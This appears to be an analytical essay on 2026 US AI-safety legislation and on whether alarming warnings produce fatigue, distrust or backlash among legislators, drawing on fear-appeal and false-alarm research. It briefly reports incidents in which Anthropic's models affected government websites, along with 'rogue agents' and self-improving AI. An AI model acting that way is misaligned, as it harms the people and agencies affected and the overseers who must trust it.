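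President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected that word but still wanted industry to lead. According to Roll Call, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, during what Solender's headline called an "AI panic".

Advocates tried to turn the alarm into specific demands. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

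In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing advanced AI. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a response to "catastrophic risks and other AI harms", a phrase that covers both, so a senator doesn't have to choose between them.

### The election and three proposals

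Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. AI had become a campaign subject, and Bill Foster, a House Democrat, told Politico that it was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him. Before the vote, he and Lieu were planning a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas, though Democrats on existing committees might not want to give up jurisdiction.

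The result does not show that voters chose candidates for their views on AI, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups favouring safety rules did better than industry-funded groups. A group's record also depends on which races it enters.

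On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the outline of a safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, and there were two other serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

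| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
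| Republican backers | None formally | None | One |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time in this field.

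None of the three bills was law on 4 December, and none is likely to become law in its present form. Every pending bill expires when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Introducing a bill in December is therefore closer to making a public commitment than to attempting a binding decision. The executive branch moved faster, despite the president's scepticism. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's existing approval system into law.

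### Causes that arrived together

Between late July and early December, legislators learned of the attack on Hugging Face, read about Coxon's resignation, heard AI companies ask for regulation, received letters from safety groups and went through an election. Any of these could have produced the December proposals. Schiff's time-series method cannot separate their effects, because it relied on three years of weekly rises and falls, and the attack and the election each happened only once.

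Legislators' own explanations help only a little, because politicians give the reasons they expect others to accept. In September, Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about the existential threat to humankind "for years". He also mentioned rogue agents, executives' warnings and the failure to regulate social media. The warnings about extinction were probably not enough on their own to produce his licensing bill, since he had heard them for years before introducing it. But he may have been waiting for the companies to ask for rules, or for his party to win.

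Two ideas in the bills predate the events of 2026. The kill switch appeared in Russell's 2023 testimony and in SB 1047 a year later, and Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill included compulsory federal testing. The events of 2026 may have won these ideas more attention and more sponsors.

The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, while none of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. The election probably explains this change better than any description of risk does. Obernolte had wanted a Democrat to concede on overriding state laws, and Democrats had less reason to do so after November.

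The other change is the power to limit the growth of AI capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues had not seen in an earlier bill, though Sanders had proposed an outright ban. It addresses Coxon's warning about self-improving AI more directly than the Hugging Face attack, so that warning is the description of danger most likely to have reached the text of a bill. But on 9 September, the week of the resignation, OpenAI had announced its support for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A legislator who had shared Coxon's fear for years could have proposed the limit in the autumn simply because one of the largest companies had stopped opposing the idea.

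## Fatigue, distrust and backlash

The warnings that helped put AI bills before Congress in the autumn of 2026 also annoyed many of the people who would have to vote on them. Some Republicans called the warnings a ploy for profit, and officials of both parties wished that AI executives would talk less. An official may resist a warning because they have heard it too often. They may also distrust the person giving it, see nothing useful to do, or dislike it enough to move to the other side, and these reactions are easy to mistake for boredom.

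### Telling the four responses apart

Warning fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings after repeated exposure or after alarms that seemed false. Backlash occurs when a message moves people away from the position it supports. Distrust is doubt about the messenger, and helplessness is doubt that the remedy will work.

| Response | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Officials who have received more warnings, by random assignment, respond less to the next one, whoever sends it |
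| Distrust | The same text does worse when it comes from one messenger than from another |
| Helplessness | The warning raises concern but not support for action, until the messenger adds a remedy |
| Backlash | Support falls below that of a control group that received no warning |

A senator who ignores a request for a briefing may be showing fatigue, distrust or backlash, or may be busy. A senator who opposed regulation before hearing a warning and still opposes it afterwards has not shown backlash.

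In 1953, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions to alarming messages. People stopped paying attention, became hostile to the communicator, or avoided the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

### What frightening messages do

Health campaigners still argue about whether frightening people helps. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments on 248 samples of people, comparing the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of those who saw a more frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

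| Comparison | *d* | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

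If half of a comparison group supported an action, an effect of 0.29 would correspond to about 61% support among those who saw the frightening message. Support would be about 67% if the message included an efficacy statement, which tells people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work, and about 58% if it didn't.

Messages without an efficacy statement were about half as effective as those with one, but on average they did not backfire. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that strong fear combined with little sense of efficacy produced the most defensive responses. Both findings can hold, since a message may persuade most people a little and still lead some to avoid the subject.

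The studies with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in other ways, but some experiments varied the statement directly. In one, the frightening message had no effect without the statement (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect with it (*d* = 0.81). Each comparison included nearly 280 people. This supports García Martínez's decision to bring up the next steps earlier in briefings.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also separated messages that stressed how severe a danger was from those that stressed how likely it was to affect the audience. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no detectable effect on behaviour. Messages that stressed both changed all three. Extinction is already as severe as a danger can be, so this suggests that an advocate would gain more from showing that the danger is plausible than from describing it more vividly.

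The researchers conclude that fear beyond a moderate level adds nothing. They may be right, but the interval in the last row of the table also allows for a modest benefit or harm.

The collection contains little about repeating a message. In one experiment from 1977, some people received a frightening message once and others several times. Both groups moved away from the recommended behaviour, with effects of −0.99 and −1.23. The two comparisons included only 40 and 46 people, so the difference between the effects could easily be chance.

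None of this work tested legislators on AI. More than half of the samples were university students, and about four in five of the messages concerned health. A senator who wants an AI law needs dozens of colleagues, and so has more reason to feel helpless than a smoker, who can quit alone. Effects on behaviour are also less certain than effects on opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

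### Gloomy messages about the climate

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a much larger experiment that compared several outcomes, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention tried to provoke negative emotions about climate change.

Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

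| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share | Provoking negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None beat the control | – |

The gloomy intervention was the most effective at getting people to share a post, but it seemed to reduce tree planting. It may have made participants feel helpless. They may also have wanted to finish the survey, since the interventions that reduced planting took the longest. After the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy one did not.

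The experiment also produced a backlash. The gloomy intervention reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated initial belief because they had not measured it beforehand. Average belief was about 86, so the loss of support among these people barely affected the overall result.

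A campaign that chose its messages by how often people shared them would have picked the gloomy message. AI campaigns could make the same mistake, because committed supporters may spread a warning that loses votes among the doubtful legislators a bill needs.

### Alarms that seem false

Warnings worth acting on often turn out to be false alarms. Suppose it costs a town $1,000 to salt its roads and $6,000 to deal with an untreated freeze. The town should salt whenever the chance of a freeze exceeds one in six. If the chance is 20%, salting is the right decision, even though the roads would not have frozen on four such nights in five. A mayor who judged the forecaster by those four nights would stop listening to sound advice.

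LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied this problem with a similar task. Over many rounds, participants saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation, then decided whether to salt a town's roads or risk a penalty. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the recommendation was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the study found a moderate cry-wolf effect among 354 participants. Reducing false alarms slightly did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Giving the probability of a freeze helped more, making people more likely to trust and follow the warnings.

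The same pattern seems to hold for real hazards. In a briefing note, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) reports that when a hazard has a high rate of false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act. It recommends that agencies be open about the reasons for false alarms.

Nobody can yet check most warnings about AI. The first large test may come in 2030, because Coxon wrote in a resignation post that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If nothing happens, many legislators will remember a false alarm, and they will be less likely to remember that Coxon wrote "could". If a warning includes a probability, advocates can at least answer that a disaster with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

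### Complaints about the messengers

The loudest complaints in September 2026 were about AI companies' motives. In interviews for Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026), Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused giant AI companies of "rent-seeking", or profiting from government favours instead of better products. He thought they wanted rules that would shut out competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, companies had often asked for regulation for that purpose. Ted Budd of North Carolina asked, "Are they generating their own demand for future security products?"

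This is distrust, and repeated warnings did not obviously cause it. Cruz had made the same accusation the year before, when GovTech reported that he told a hearing AI legislation was the product of far-fetched warnings by wealthy entrepreneurs and their corporate allies. His distrust did not keep him out of the Senate talks with Klobuchar and Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that sources thought their bill was the only one with a chance before 2027.

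Coxon's case was the best answer to the charge of greed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity. Two colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction, but sceptics could dismiss them more easily because they still worked at the company. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

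In October the complaints came from both parties. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers and White House advisers now saw AI leaders as a political liability, partly because they alternated between promises of prosperity and warnings of doom. The four members of Congress she quoted had quite different grievances:

- John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the industry was out of touch and bad at selling AI's benefits.
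- Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Dario Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary".
- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said billionaires could not be trusted with decisions about safety.
- Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

Only Moreno objected to alarm itself. Khanna and Murphy distrusted the companies but wanted more protection from AI, so a safety advocate with no ties to the industry might find them receptive. Administration officials had another reason for distrust. Amodei met with President Trump in late September but did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about the incidents only on 8 October. One official said, "They were hiding the ball."

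Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. OpenAI said it had engaged with both parties and was talking to people around the country about AI's benefits. Neither reply, as Curi reported it, addressed the complaint about mixing talk of prosperity with talk of doom. Engagious had already found that executives' warnings did not convince conservative voters, so the companies' leaders may be poor messengers even when they are right.

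### Whether extinction talk serves the industry

Critics on the left and right agree that AI companies gain from their own warnings, but disagree about how. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that the warnings help companies avoid regulation. In 1953 American cigarette makers decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril writes, instead shift attention to future threats, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

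Kayser-Bril supports the argument with the order of events. Official documents on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped developing them. That September Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

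This shows that the language of European officials changed, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could explain the change without any strategy. Events after the speech also fit the theory poorly. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 added duties for the most capable general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the Commission did not formally propose loosening the Act until November 2025. Kayser-Bril does not claim that executives planned the strategy together, and thinks it more likely that they saw the story's power and used it.

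Cruz has nearly the opposite theory, that the companies want regulation. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest a third motive. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money so fast that a slowdown might suit them financially.

Each theory predicts different lobbying. If Cruz is right, companies should support rules that burden small competitors most. Yet OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which critics called a threat to start-ups, a year after its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. This fits Kayser-Bril's theory better, because a company that wanted to seem responsible without taking on the burden would warn in general terms and resist specific duties. The companies did not act together in 2026 either. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI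 was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

Other evidence counts against simple versions of the critique. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have no company to protect, and Stephen Hawking issued his warnings years before ChatGPT. California's prosecutors now cite OpenAI's past warnings as proof that it knew of the danger. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not make the public less concerned about present harms, though their study did not test officials. The critique gives more reason to examine what a company supports in a bill than to doubt that the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

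### How AI became a party matter

Distrust of a messenger can turn into a division between parties. Jacobson and colleagues identify four features of a bill that can cause this division: how its supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who argues for it, and which existing field of policy it falls into. A proposal to tax robots, for example, revives old disagreements about taxation. Both parties tend to keep listening to academics, while civil rights groups or technology executives may alienate one of them.

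Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for the way supporters of early state bills attached AI to whichever policy area was most receptive. Their survey dates from late 2021 and early 2022, so it can show that legislators of both parties once supported regulation, but not when or why they diverged. Their case studies cannot show that warnings caused the division, because legislators received different arguments for many reasons at once.

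Whether state legislators divide by party over AI depends on the type of bill. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, and his colleagues examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and the recorded votes on them. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), he said that Democrats were more interested in bills that protected consumers, such as a ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names. There was no clear party pattern on bills to attract investment. Asked about extinction and mass unemployment, Parinandi said that legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem.

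By 2026 much of the argument was taking place inside the Republican Party. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described Hawley opposing Cruz's attempts to block state AI rules and urging Republicans to stand up for workers and children. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reported that, after Trump's "hoax" remark, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the dangers seriously. Their break with Trump shows that the party had not united against the warnings.

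### The argument that rules help China

Opponents of regulation most often reply that it would hand the lead in AI to China. Cruz told an interviewer that America could not win the race with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states", according to a transcript published by the fact-checker Gigafact. Punchbowl News' *The Republican rift on AI* reports that Republican leaders had expected this argument to make overriding state laws easy, but it split the party.

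Cruz's version is an argument against 50 different laws, so an advocate of a single strict national law could accept it. Budd went further, telling Raw Story that America need not slow down while China does not. But he also wanted companies to focus their engineering on safety, which a law could require.

How much a rule would shrink the American lead over China depends on the rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a law adds two months of testing before each release. Customers would get new models later, but researchers could keep developing the next model during the test, so the lead in research might hardly change. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would shrink the lead much more unless China accepted one too. A legislator who cites China to oppose incident reporting is therefore using an argument that applies mainly to a pause.

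The China argument alone is not evidence of backlash, because Cruz was using it before Coxon resigned and a senator who repeats it may be stating an old position.

### Whether anyone has measured fatigue

No study seems to have measured warning fatigue about AI among legislators or directors, so the evidence is limited to a few remarks. In Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), the president made a cry-wolf argument, dismissing the warnings because the same people had predicted death before. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same member thought it would be "a waste" to have staff learn a great deal about AI, and preferred to leave that to a select committee. That preference seems to reflect a heavy workload more than warning fatigue.

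Congress's slowness is not evidence of fatigue with AI warnings. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described increasingly urgent warnings meeting political intransigence, but Congress had also passed no law on catastrophic risk when the warnings were new.

The events of September suggest otherwise. More than three years after the extinction statement, Coxon's post made much the same claim, and within days dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. If repetition had worn Congress out, the response should have been weaker than in 2023. But Coxon was a new messenger who had made a personal sacrifice, and the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier, so members may have responded to this warning even if they were tired of the old ones.

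An advocacy group could use email to test whether repeated warnings cause fatigue. It would send a warning every month for six months to a randomly chosen half of the 7,300 state legislative offices and nothing to the other half, then send every office the same new message. If 15% of the offices that had received no warnings opened it, the test would have a good chance of detecting a drop to about 12.5% among the others. The advocacy group could also randomly vary whether the final message came from itself or an unfamiliar sender, to learn whether offices had tired of the subject or only of the sender.
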